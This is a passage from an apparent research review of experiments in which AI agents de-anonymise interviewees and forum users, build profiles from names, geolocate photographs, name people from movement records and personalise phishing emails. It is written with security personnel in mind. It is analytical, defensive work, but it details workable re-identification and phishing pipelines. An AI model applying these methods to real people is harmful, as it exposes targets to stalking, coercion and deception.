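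In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) worked independently on the same transcripts and also identified six scientists. They could not tell whether these were the six that Li had found, because neither study published names. In one case, the agent found that an interviewee had described their approach to research in nearly the same words on a public profile. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, and Li and colleagues searched all 1,250 transcripts, not only those of scientists.

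| Study | Transcripts searched | What counted as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 from scientists who mentioned published work | A match to a specific publication | 6 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 from scientists | A name that the researchers judged correct | 9 |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists only | A name supported by several clues and public evidence | 6 |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | A person or small group, such as a paper's authors, supported by evidence | 53 |
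| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | The same person in at least three of four runs | 43 |

Three separate teams linked between 5% and 7% of the 125 scientists to a person or a publication, and the two full searches flagged about 4% of all participants. No participant confirmed any of these matches. Wen and Li required repeated runs to agree, which removes random errors but not a mistake that the agent makes every time. The filter was still useful. In their first pass, the agent was confident about 124 transcripts, but for 60 of these it had found only the published dataset itself, and for three it had found a business.

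The manual checks could also miss correct answers, because none of these studies counts an identification as a success if there is too little evidence online to confirm it.

### Searching a whole forum in four stages

An agent that browses the web separately for each person takes minutes per target. To search many accounts at once, Lermen and colleagues built a system with a fixed sequence of steps. In its main test, it started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An adversary who already had a list of a laboratory's staff would search in this direction. The system works in four stages:

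1. Extract: a language model reads what an account has posted and condenses it into a short profile, with facts such as occupation, city and interests.
2. Search: software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Comparing these numbers is fast, and produces a shortlist of the accounts most like the target.
3. Reason: a language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest match or none. In the main test, a stronger model then checks that choice.
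4. Calibrate: the system estimates how likely each match is to be correct and reports only those above a threshold.

The researchers ran the system with and without the reasoning stage to measure what that stage contributed. They also adapted the program that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used on the Netflix ratings.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
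| Search without reasoning | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search with reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Adding a reasoning stage doubled recall at 90% precision and increased it tenfold at 99%. The larger gain probably combines improvements in finding the right people and in judging when to give no answer. The reasoning stage also changed how the system measured its confidence, from the gap between the top two candidates to the language model's own confidence score. Much of the gain at 99% may therefore come from better judgments about when to give no answer.

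Another of the team's tests supports this reading. They split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and had the system match the two parts of each history. Ranking the proposed matches from most to least plausible raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%, although it changed none of the matches.

The 45.1% recall is also uncertain. It represents about 445 correct matches, and at 99% precision the system can have made only four or five mistakes. One or two more would have forced a stricter threshold and lowered recall. In their analysis of pool sizes, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% at the same precision with the full pool. Both figures are far above the 4.4% for search alone.

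The older method's 0.1% is a poor measure of what was possible before language models, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for tables of ratings, not for forum posts. Ko and colleagues compared old and new methods on the Netflix data, using pools of 1,000 subscribers. Given two ratings with deliberate errors in the scores and dates, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right record 79% of the time. The older method was right 60% of the time when its tolerance for wrong dates matched the errors, and an agent running Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time. With eight ratings, all three exceeded 97%. On this data, only the GPT-5 agent clearly outperformed the older method, and only when information was very scarce. The agents' larger advantage is that they can use ordinary writing.

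None of these experiments compares agents with skilled people. Lermen and colleagues write that their agent did in minutes what would take a dedicated investigator hours, but they report no trial of investigators on the same accounts. A patient person could probably follow the same clues to a single target. The technologist Jacob Hoffman-Andrews made a similar point, telling CyberScoop that language models "work fast and don't get bored". But searching a whole forum by comparing 987 people with 89,000 accounts involves about 88 million possible pairs, which is more than any team of investigators could read, so at this scale agents can do something that people cannot.

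### Larger pools and rarer matches

Recall fell slowly as the pool of accounts grew. At 90% precision, the system with reasoning found 68% of people in a pool of 1,000, 63% in a pool of 10,000 and 55% in the full pool of 89,000. With search alone, recall fell from 48% in the smallest of these pools to 27% in the largest.

Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results in which recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of accounts. Extending the line gives a recall of 45% among a million accounts and 27% among 100 million. The first figure is a moderate extrapolation, but the second assumes that the line holds over a further hundredfold increase. Identification can get worse much faster than that in large pools, as in the example from Rocher and colleagues.

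Every LinkedIn profile in this test had a matching account, so the base rate was 100%. To study rarer matches, the researchers used the split Reddit histories again and added 5,000 users without the later half of their history in the pool. They calculated how the system would perform at different base rates, and estimated that it would still have a recall of about 9% at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match.

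This estimate is based on very little evidence about false matches. At that base rate and recall, precision stays at 90% only if the system wrongly matches about one in a million of the users without a match. The test included 5,000 such users. One false match among them would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%, so the system must have made none at the chosen threshold. But a system with a true error rate of one in 5,000 would have a 37% chance of making no false matches in the same test. The result shows that the system can recognise some matches as unusually strong, but not that nine in ten of its answers would be right in a search of millions of people.

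### Newer models on invented interviews

The most recent of these tests checks agents' answers against known identities without relying on forum accounts. Wen and Li started with 822 people who had answered questions from the public on Reddit under their own names and had linked to websites about themselves. A language model used facts from those websites to write an invented interview for each person, leaving out names. Human readers could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then had agents try to identify the subjects, with search results from the original Reddit forum blocked.

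The researchers tested nine models in 15 configurations. The five best configurations each found the right person for 47% to 48% of the interviews. This measure is generous because it counts a response as correct if any of several guesses is right. Keeping only the guesses that a model marked as high confidence gives a better idea of what an adversary could rely on. For the six strongest configurations, this raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, gave confident and mostly correct answers for about 39% of the interviews.

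Some of this success came from what the models had learned in training. Without web access, three models correctly identified between 15% and 28% of the subjects. Many of the subjects were journalists, film-makers, company founders and other people with a public presence. A model is unlikely to have learned as much about a naval technician or a junior laboratory assistant.

To identify less well-known people, an agent has to find information online. Agents identified the person 91% of the time once the right name appeared in their search results, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. More searching did not reliably help. The five best configurations performed almost equally well, although the slowest took about six times as long as the fastest.

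Real interviews were much harder, and the same researchers verified matches for only 3.4% of Anthropic's transcripts. They used a smaller model for that search and counted only matches that recurred, which explains part of the gap. But GPT-5 Mini, an older small model, found 39% of the subjects in the invented interviews, so model strength cannot explain the whole gap. The invented interviews were probably easier because each drew on facts that the researchers had already found online, while real people also talk about things that no website mentions.

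An agent can also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables of ten records each, one anonymised and one not, with exactly one person in common, and asked an ordinary question about the data. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 46 of 60 tasks and GPT-5 did so in 8. Matching such small tables was far easier than searching the web. The result is most relevant to an employer who gives an agent anonymised staff records for routine analysis.

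### Why test subjects may be easier to find

A test of re-identification overstates the danger if its subjects are easier to find than the people an adversary would seek. This selection bias is hard to avoid because researchers need to know who their subjects are, and the people they can identify with certainty have usually made their identities public. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that users who link their accounts to their names may reveal more than truly pseudonymous users do, even after a language model has removed the obvious identifiers. Users who expect readers to know who they are have little reason to be vague about details such as their jobs.

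Researchers also tend to choose people who have written a lot. The split Reddit histories came from users with at least 200 comments over three years or more. This selection is clearest in a study by Ko and colleagues of search records that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 with the names removed. An agent identified 10 people from 40 search histories, but the researchers had chosen those 40 from about 1.6 million because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. The same team found one person in 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of no more than 12 potential users, and could confirm the name because the group was their own. They state that such cases cannot show how often identification would succeed in practice.

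An adversary could also succeed where the experiments failed by adding purchased records, spending longer on one valuable target or acting on a guess that a researcher would reject as unproven. Models have also improved since Lermen and colleagues ran their tests with models from late 2025. The rates they measured are therefore neither an upper limit on what a state could do nor a good estimate of the risk to an average person.

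One of their experiments shows how much posting less helps. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in more than one community, treated each person's posts in different communities as separate accounts, and tried to match them using only what the person had said about films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Trained security personnel who post rarely should therefore be harder to identify than most subjects of these studies, but they become easier to identify as their posts accumulate over the life of an account.

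### How far the results apply to laboratory staff and soldiers

Scientists in these studies are a close proxy for laboratory staff. Professors were the easiest large group to identify in the invented interviews. Averaged over all configurations, agents confidently and correctly named 51% of them but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li attribute this to public indexes of academic work, where the combination of institution, research topic and list of papers often matches only one person. Hacker News users are a reasonable proxy for engineers at AI companies, since many do similar work and discuss it in similar terms.

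Staff who do classified or proprietary work have more protection, because an agent can't match a project description to an unpublished paper. But their earlier papers and regular co-authors remain visible, and Li's seventh case shows how those can lead to the right team.

The measured precision would also change in a search of a real laboratory, because some staff would have no account to find. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 staff have pseudonymous accounts on a forum. At the recall measured in the LinkedIn test, the system would find about 108 of those accounts. It might also match some of the other 800 staff to strangers' accounts, but the test can't be used to estimate how many, because everyone in it had an account.

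These results transfer poorly to soldiers. None of the studies tested soldiers as a group, and most soldiers have no publications for an agent to find. Many also share the same job, age and base, as Golle's figures for Camp Pendleton showed. Perhaps the nearest comparison is the software careers forum, where people wrote about their work in general terms and the agent named a quarter of them. However, they all had public LinkedIn profiles.

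Soldiers' most revealing traces, such as a logged run or a relative's photograph, also differ from the material used in these studies. The agents worked from text the subject had written or spoken, or from ratings and search records. A soldier who complains online about a particular barracks and the month of his posting gives an agent something to search for, but the web seldom has a public list of who was there. A purchased list like those the Duke team bought could partly fill that gap, but none of these studies gave an agent one.

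## Experiments in which agents build a profile from a name

An adversary often starts with a name, because staff pages, author lists and purchased mailing lists all supply names by employer. The agent then has to find out what else is public about that person and what can be inferred from it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 30 first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference, whom they picked at random and asked for consent. They gave the agent only each person's full name and main affiliation.

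### How the agent worked

The agent searches in rounds. In each round, a language model writes search queries based on the facts it has and the gaps it noticed in the previous round. It reads the search engine's short previews and opens only the pages that look relevant, new and useful. After checking that a page is about the right person, it adds, corrects or deletes facts in the profile. At the end of the round, it looks for conclusions that follow from several pages together.

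Chen and colleagues sort the results into their three tiers: facts stated outright, facts inferred from one source (such as placing someone in Melbourne from the hook turn), and facts combined from several sources. They asked 60 other people how invasive each tier would feel, and the respondents rated the combined facts most invasive.

Two checkers verified every fact by hand. For comparison, three PhD students in computer science profiled the same people without the agent.

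| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| PhD students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

GPT-4.1 produced the longest profiles, but about 21 of its 101 facts were wrong, compared with about 7 of Gemini's 96. Gemini found more correct facts, about 89 compared with GPT-4.1's 80. Without web access, GPT-4o gave about four facts per person and none was right, so the agent was not simply recalling these people from its training.

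A profile made with Gemini cost less than $3. Eighteen minutes of an investigator's time at $50 an hour would cost about $15, so the saving on a single target is modest. Gemini was slightly slower than the students. According to the paper's summary, the agent achieves over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes, but with these computer scientists only the GPT-4o version achieved both, and it refused nearly a third of the requests. The agent's speed matters more for large groups, since an adversary can run many copies at once.

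### Whether the agent found more than people could

The agent recorded six times as many facts as the students, which shows that it took fuller notes but does not establish that it discovered things the students could not. The students drew on an average of 14.6 web pages per person, slightly more than the 12.8 that the agent used with Gemini. They wrote down about one fact per page, while the agent wrote down more than seven. A researcher's homepage typically lists degrees, employers, papers and prizes, and a student who opened it would have seen them all.

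The students were also not professional investigators, and they spent only 18 minutes on each person. A fairer test would give trained analysts several hours and ask them to record every fact at the same level of detail as the agent. Photographs may be an exception, since 83% of the agent's matches were correct when it used Gemini, compared with only 40% of the students' matches.

The experiment measured precision but not recall, because the checkers could judge whether a reported fact was true but had no complete list of what was public about each person. An agent could therefore score 93% and still miss the most damaging page.

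Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 30 volunteers of varied jobs and ages, who checked their own profiles. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found an average of 68 facts in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. The same model scored 79% with the computer scientists, although the paper describes the volunteer results as slightly more conservative. The scores are hard to compare because different people checked the facts in each test, and the kinds of facts probably differed too. The volunteers knew more about themselves than an outside checker would, but some may have accepted flattering guesses about their character.

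### Where accuracy collapsed

Accuracy varied widely by kind of information. GPT-4.1 was right about accomplishments 96% of the time, but only 50% of the time about career history and 48% about skills and courses. For personality, values and beliefs, its accuracy was 21%. Gemini scored 98% on that category, but 59% on basic identity, which covers name, ethnicity, sex and age.

An adversary relying on GPT-4.1's profiles would therefore know which awards a scientist had won but have only an even chance of knowing where she had worked. Getting a previous employer wrong could ruin a fake recruiter's approach. Gemini's high score on personality also calls for some caution, because a checker using public pages can confirm that someone wrote warmly about teamwork but not that she values it.

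### Why a long list of facts can be worth little

Counting the facts in a profile gives them all equal weight. Accomplishments and links to online profiles were the most common kinds of fact in these profiles, but a scientist's ten papers can add ten facts from which an adversary learns little more than her field. Facts from one source also overlap. A line on a CV might give her university, degree and graduation year, but anyone who knew the university and degree could often guess the year from her age.

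The agent found almost nothing about health or finances, which the 60 survey respondents rated as the most sensitive categories. They rated accomplishments among the least sensitive. Someone planning to coerce a laboratory technician might learn more from one of the broker records the Duke team bought, some of which listed income and credit rating, than from ninety facts about her publications.

A single conclusion drawn from several traces can matter more than the rest of the profile. The agent followed a link on one volunteer's homepage to a public account for sharing hobbies. Some posts gave locations around cafés near the volunteer's work in one city, and the weekend posts came from another city. The agent used these posts to work out the weekly commute and the location of the family home. It also estimated the volunteer's wealth from the price and frequency of restaurant meals. The volunteer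 confirmed the conclusions and was shocked by them. Revealing the commute alone could endanger a bodyguard or an intelligence officer.

This is the study's clearest example of an agent reconstructing a pattern of life, but Chen and colleagues chose it as an illustration and do not report how many other volunteers' profiles contained anything comparable. A better measure than the number of facts would be how often an agent finds a few specific things a security officer has listed in advance, such as a home address, a current project or a regular journey.

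### What people reveal in their own posts

A search by name mainly finds the person's professional profiles and what employers and universities have published about them. Health, money and family troubles are more likely to appear in posts under a pseudonym, and language models can infer a good deal from those posts too.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of this ability. Earlier privacy research had concentrated on whether a model might repeat personal data from its training. Staab and colleagues studied what a model could work out about the writer of a text it had never seen, and found that common anonymisation methods did not prevent this. The hook-turn example comes from their study. Later researchers gave models more of the work. Some built agents that collect the posts themselves. Lermen and colleagues used inferred facts to search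 for the writer's name, and Chen and colleagues had their agent combine inferences from across the web.

AutoProfiler is an agent system that collects the posts itself. It starts from a pseudonymous account, not a name, and Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, divided the job among four agents:

- The Strategist decides what to do next.
- The Retriever collects the account's posts and comments.
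- The Extractor proposes facts about the writer, with the evidence for each and a confidence score.
- The Summarizer removes duplicates and resolves contradictions.

The researchers tested AutoProfiler on 250 Reddit users, 220 Twitter users and 300 invented people from a public test set. The invented people give the cleanest measure because their correct details are known. Using GPT-4, AutoProfiler got their occupations right 95% of the time and their locations 88%. Staab and colleagues' simpler method, using the same model, scored 74% and 80%. With the newer GPT-5, AutoProfiler's lead shrank slightly, to 19 percentage points for occupation and 5 for location.

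Du and colleagues masked names, places and organisations in the Twitter posts before AutoProfiler read them. Its facts about the users were still right 82% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the group. For the public figures, they also gave the finished profile to GPT-4 and asked who it described. GPT-4 named the right person 92% of the time when it had written the profile itself, compared with 72% when the Extractor had worked alone. They had told GPT-4 that the person was well known and let it draw on its memory, but that memory would be little help in naming a naval technician.

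The Reddit accounts are closer to what an adversary would find. AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 facts about each user, and two of the researchers accepted every high-confidence fact in their sample. They did not know who the users were, so they could judge only whether each fact followed from the posts, not whether the posts were true.

More than half of the facts across the Reddit accounts were sensitive but did not readily identify anyone, on subjects such as health and relationships. Fewer than 5% of the users gave an explicit identifier, and users who revealed sensitive matters tended to share less identifying information. This caution helps only while nobody links the account to the person's name. Du and colleagues used LinkedIn's search filters to narrow each of the ten most identifiable users to fewer than five profiles. For one user, location, occupation, education and gender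 left a single match, and other details such as age also fitted. Anyone who made that match could connect the user's posts about a family trauma to a name and employer.

AutoProfiler built a full profile in about 30 seconds for $0.59. The researchers estimated that the same work would take a person about an hour and cost about 50 times as much. This saving is much larger than in Chen and colleagues' test, mainly because AutoProfiler only read posts from one platform and did not have to search the web.

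### Whether a profile makes deception more effective

Judging a profile by how well it helps someone deceive its subject is more practical than counting the facts in it. Most experiments on this use spear phishing, the sending of an email tailored to one recipient to get them to click a harmful link or reveal a password.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agents and cybersecurity, reports that a system built by Kim and colleagues in 2025 collected email addresses with 96% accuracy and phone numbers with 71%. An email address or phone number could be more useful to a fake recruiter than dozens of facts about a target's career, because the recruiter first needs a way to reach the target.

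Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested the process from web search to phishing email on 101 volunteers, mostly from universities. An agent searched the web for each person in the automated groups and wrote a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. A language model then used the profile to write an email. The volunteers clicked on 54% of the fully automated emails, 54% of those written by human experts and 12% of ordinary spam.

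The agent's tie with the experts is weaker evidence of its skill than it seems. Each group had about 25 people, so chance alone could have moved a 54% click rate by nearly 20 points either way. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, without researching each recipient. The volunteers had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

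A much larger field test gave lower figures. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For 3,310 of them, a set of small language models searched the web for each person's email address, summarised the findings and wrote a personal message. A researcher with experience in phishing did the same by hand for 100 others, with five minutes to research each person and two to write the message.

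| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Personalised by the researcher | 24.2% |
| Personalised by language models | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 3.7% |

Personalising an email automatically cost about $0.03 and took 45 seconds. The researcher's emails worked more than twice as well as the automated ones but drew on the same kind of public information, so much of the difference must come from how that information was selected and used. The researchers chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and in a brief trial ChatGPT produced better profiles. A stronger model might narrow the gap without finding any new traces.

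The advantage over generic emails is probably smaller than the reported figures. The paper states that personalisation almost triples the click rate, while BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from a research institute behind the study, puts the increase at 2.4 times, which matches a comparison with the human-written generic email. But the web search had found nothing about most recipients of generic emails. Among the 600 who had public information but still received a generic email, the click rate averaged about 6%, and the rate for personalised emails was a little under twice that. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which BIFOLD gives as one reason to expect higher click rates elsewhere.

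People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the automated personal emails, compared with more than 12% for people with short or medium profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models wrote vaguer emails when they had too many details to choose from, but the share of a profile's words that appeared in the email barely changed, from 18% to 17%. Another possibility is that people with long public records are senior staff who have learned to ignore the many unsolicited invitations they receive.

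### A few correct details matter most

Other experiments help explain why more information may add so little. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated emails from the public Instagram accounts of 200 people but never sent them. Ten to fifteen posts supplied most of the usable context. An account typically named eight or nine people, places and organisations, but only one or two real details appeared in each email, and the model invented most of the other details.

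The kind of detail also matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write emails to 180 American workers using progressively more information about them. The workers said they would click 32% of the time when an email used only their workplace. Adding their name and job title raised this to 36%, and adding their responsibilities made no difference. Adding a colleague's name and a shared project raised it to 43%. For an impostor targeting security personnel, a colleague's post or a paper's author list may therefore be more useful than another fact about the target.

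One worker grew suspicious of a message because it mentioned lesson plans, which the worker did not write. Mistakes like those in GPT-4.1's career histories could therefore warn a target, so an adversary would need to check the few facts used in a message. As the emails became more personal, the workers who would not click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them, so a security office might never hear of a failed attempt.

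These workers knew the emails were fake and had supplied the details themselves, so the percentages do not predict what would happen in a real inbox. The increase between levels is more informative than any single figure and suggests what an accurate profile could add.

Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to the fake job offers that North Korean groups have used. Their 30 volunteers chose the most appealing job suggestions from a mixed set, half of which drew on the agent's profile of them. When the other half used no information about the person, 90% of the choices were suggestions based on the profile. The share fell to 73% when the other half came from an ordinary model with web search and reasoning, so an adversary could get part of the benefit from a much simpler tool. The test measured how appealing the suggestions seemed, but not whether anyone would reply to a stranger or open a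 file in response to one.

### Security personnel and newer models

No published experiment appears to have had an agent profile soldiers, bodyguards, intelligence staff or employees of sensitive laboratories and then checked the results. In the nearest case involving officials, described by Czybik and colleagues, Hazell used a language model and Wikipedia pages to write phishing emails to more than 600 members of the British parliament but did not send them. Members of parliament are also much better documented than most civil servants.

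Computer scientists are a reasonable stand-in for researchers at AI laboratories, who often publish at the same conferences. Chen and colleagues describe the results as a probable upper bound on exposure because computer scientists have such extensive public records. That bound may hold for a junior soldier with no publications, but it is less likely to hold for someone whose relatives post often or whose records a broker sells, because the agent used only public web pages.

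Developers have since replaced all the models used to build these profiles. Chen and colleagues used versions from 2024 and early 2025, and the newest model in the AutoProfiler tests was GPT-5. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about careers and write more convincing messages. They should help least with people who have little public information, since an agent that searches for a technician with no online presence can only report that it found nothing or make something up.

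## Experiments with photographs, movement records and metadata

Photographs and phone locations contain information that nobody wrote down, so an agent has to interpret them before it can search for anything. Researchers have tested how well models do this with photographs, simulated movements and the records that AI agents leave when people use them. Models interpret photographs well, but much of the analysis of movement records and network traffic still relies on older statistical methods.

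### Locating ordinary photographs

Deleting the coordinates from a photo file leaves the shop signs, plants and buildings in the picture. A multimodal model (a language model that also interprets images) can use these to estimate where the photo was taken. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested two low-cost models on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world that had no famous landmarks or other obvious clues.

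| Model and method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, direct question | 7.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, direct question with web search | 11.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, step-by-step method with web search | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, step-by-step method with web search | 25.7% | 58.5% |

In the step-by-step method, the model first listed the visual clues and then narrowed the location from country to street. The median error was 9 km for Gemini and 29 km for GPT-5 mini. Processing the whole set cost $95 with Gemini (about 18 cents per photograph) and $64 with GPT-5 mini (about 12 cents).

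Web search improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy at street level but not at city level. This may be because a search engine can look up a shop's name but is less useful for identifying a hillside. In line with this, Gemini's reasoning mentioned signs 69% of the time when it placed a photograph within 1 km, and relied more on vegetation and climate when it got only the region right. One photograph showed the signs of three retail chains, and the model combined these clues to find a shopping district in Austin, Texas, that had all three.

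In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared how well models and people locate photographs. They took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of homes, and recruited 268 people online who could search the web but had little experience of the task. The recruits located 6% of the photographs to within 564 metres, a threshold from California's privacy law, compared with 17% for GPT-5 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median error was 37 km for people and under 5 km for both models, but the models' medians overstate their accuracy because they exclude photographs for which a model gave no answer, about a fifth of the set for GPT-5.

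In a further test on 50 street scenes from across the United States, OpenAI's o3 placed 8 (16%) within 564 metres of the correct location without web search and 17 (34%) with it. The sample is small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Neither model was compared with experts. In an earlier benchmark, *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (2025), the eight human volunteers included some of the researchers and had little or no experience of GeoGuessr, an online game about locating street scenes. These comparisons show that a model can give an untrained stalker or recruiter an ability they lacked, but not that it can locate pictures that would defeat a trained investigator.

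### Why photo benchmarks disagree

Results depend heavily on the choice of pictures, so a single percentage means little without a description of the test set. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro located 49% of 300 images to within 1 km, nearly twice the share that the newer Gemini 3 Flash located among Shi and colleagues' photographs.

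*Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in testing that had favoured specialised location software over general models. Such software learns from a reference collection of photographs with known locations, or searches it for similar pictures. In one widely used set of street scenes, 98% of the test pictures came from photographers who also had pictures in the reference collection. The software could therefore do well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits instead of the place.

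The best specialised tool's accuracy at naming the country fell from 74% to 47% when other pictures by the same photographers were removed from its collection. Removing the same number of random pictures made almost no difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 66% and GPT-6.1 Sol 58% without using the collection. On 4,536 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, Gemini placed 24% within 1 km of the correct location and GPT placed 17%. The best specialised tool placed 12% after the same photographers' other pictures were removed. The general models may have seen some of these old public photographs in training, which would inflate their scores too.

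For a sailor whose pictures are in no such collection, a general model that anyone can use is probably now a greater threat than specialised software. But the flaw could also help an observer who already has some of the sailor's photographs with coordinates, such as a holiday album. These might help the observer locate a later picture that has no coordinates, because the same person took both.

Photo estimates also tend to be either very close or very far off. Gemini 3 Flash's median error was 9 km, but its mean was 521 km because a few guesses landed in the wrong part of the world. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that models lean towards well-known landmarks and places common in their training data. A second photograph from the same trip may therefore not expose a wrong guess, since a model could place two pictures of an obscure harbour at the same famous one.

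None of these benchmarks focused on military sites or laboratories. A photograph of open sea from a ship's deck offers few clues to its location, and Shi and colleagues tested no indoor scenes. But the benchmarks that cover the whole world are harder than the task many observers face. Someone who knows that a unit uses one of five bases only has to choose among those five, and can compare the picture with satellite images of each.

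### Finding a home and a name in movement records

The first step in analysing a phone's movements is to find where it spends most nights, probably the owner's home, and where it spends weekdays, probably their workplace. A short program can do this, and a language model adds nothing to this step. In 2007 John Krumm used two weeks of GPS positions from 172 drivers to estimate where they lived. He then looked up the homes in a telephone directory and correctly named about 5% of the drivers. Finding a gap in a sailor's record of runs is simpler still, since it only requires comparing dates.

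Ordinary machine learning can also match an unnamed trail to a known person. *TraceHiding* (2025) describes the standard task, called trajectory-user linking. A program learns from trails whose owners are known and then picks the most likely owner of a new one. It can recognise only people whose earlier movements it has learned from. According to the survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026), language models are more useful when a task depends on what people do at a place, which coordinates capture poorly. They can also search for people who aren't in any existing set of trails.

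Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested such a search on 43 people in Switzerland who had consented. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and, where there was one, workplace. They had studied a data broker's records to make the simulation realistic. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then worked in stages:

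1. They found the likely home and workplace and converted them to addresses.
2. They checked the home in a public register of buildings. A detached house usually points to one household, but a large block of flats could end the search.
3. They looked for residents' names in directories and compared them with employers' websites and social media.

The agents offered 19 names, of which 18 were right (95% precision). Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. From their own web searches, the researchers judged that 25 of the 43 people could be identified. The agents correctly named 18 of these 25 (72%), and their one wrong name was for someone outside this group. This suggests that the agents reduced the work of identifying people but did not find anyone a human searcher could not. The researchers did not time a human analyst, however, so how much work the agents saved is unknown.

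Thees and colleagues contrast their result with Krumm's 5%, but the comparison is weak evidence about language models. Krumm used recordings from real drivers and a single directory that lacked many of their addresses. In the Swiss test, the simulated points clustered around the correct home, and a public residential register listed 19 of the 43 participants. A conventional program with access to the same registers might have named many of the participants. Thees and colleagues did not test one, so it is unknown how much the agents contributed.

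The building check matters for security personnel because a search of this kind would probably stop at a barracks, where a soldier shares an address with hundreds of others. An officer who lives with his family in a detached house is much easier to name.

The experiment measured identification but did not test whether a routine could be inferred. Only the home and workplace were real, and the researchers added invented leisure stops to make them harder to find. The experiment also did not use heart rate, sleep or other readings from a watch, so its results do not extend to such data.

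### Traces left by agents that staff use themselves

An engineer who asks an agent to plan a trip or research a supplier creates records on other people's computers. The agent may open dozens of websites and send tool calls, which are requests to outside services such as maps or shops. Even when encryption hides the content, the size and timing of the traffic remain visible. Three studies tested what an observer could learn from each kind of record.

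In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people and had agents carry out 4,000 tasks for them. Other language models then tried to recover 17 facts about each person from the tool calls. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct users' questions from the websites that research agents visited. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used only the size and timing of encrypted traffic in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*.

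| Study | What an observer must see | Who might see it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Requests that the agent sends and the replies | The service it calls, or a gateway that handles all its calls | 26% of facts correct, compared with 18% from guessing |
| Jeong and colleagues | Names of the websites the agent visits | An internet provider or the operator of a local network | The kind of task, more often than its exact subject |
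| Zhang and colleagues | Size and timing of encrypted traffic | Anyone monitoring the user's connection | Which of 50 agents was in use, with 87% accuracy |

The content of tool calls revealed far more than their pattern. When Duan and colleagues gave their default model only a list of the tools the agent had used, in order, it got 15% of the facts right, which was worse than guessing with no records. Adding the text of the requests raised this to 28%. A service that receives an agent's search terms can therefore learn much more than one that only logs that a search took place.

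The websites a research agent visits are revealing because there are so many of them. Jeong and colleagues counted 70 to 140 for a typical question. They had GPT-4o reconstruct 20 questions from the websites visited and GPT-4 score the results from 0 to 1. The reconstructions averaged 0.77 for the kind of task and 0.52 for the specific subject. Hiding 60% of the websites hardly changed the score for the kind of task, and adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the results. A laboratory that runs such an agent on its own computers to keep its research confidential could still reveal the general topic to its internet provider, unless it also hides which sites the agent contacts.

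The same researchers simulated a week of browsing by invented people. For most of them, a model inferred 12 to 14 of 32 personal traits fairly accurately. But the researchers had written five of each person's traits into the questions, and some traits are easy to guess. The average score for veteran status was 0.90, but most people are not veterans, so a program that always answered "no" would also score well.

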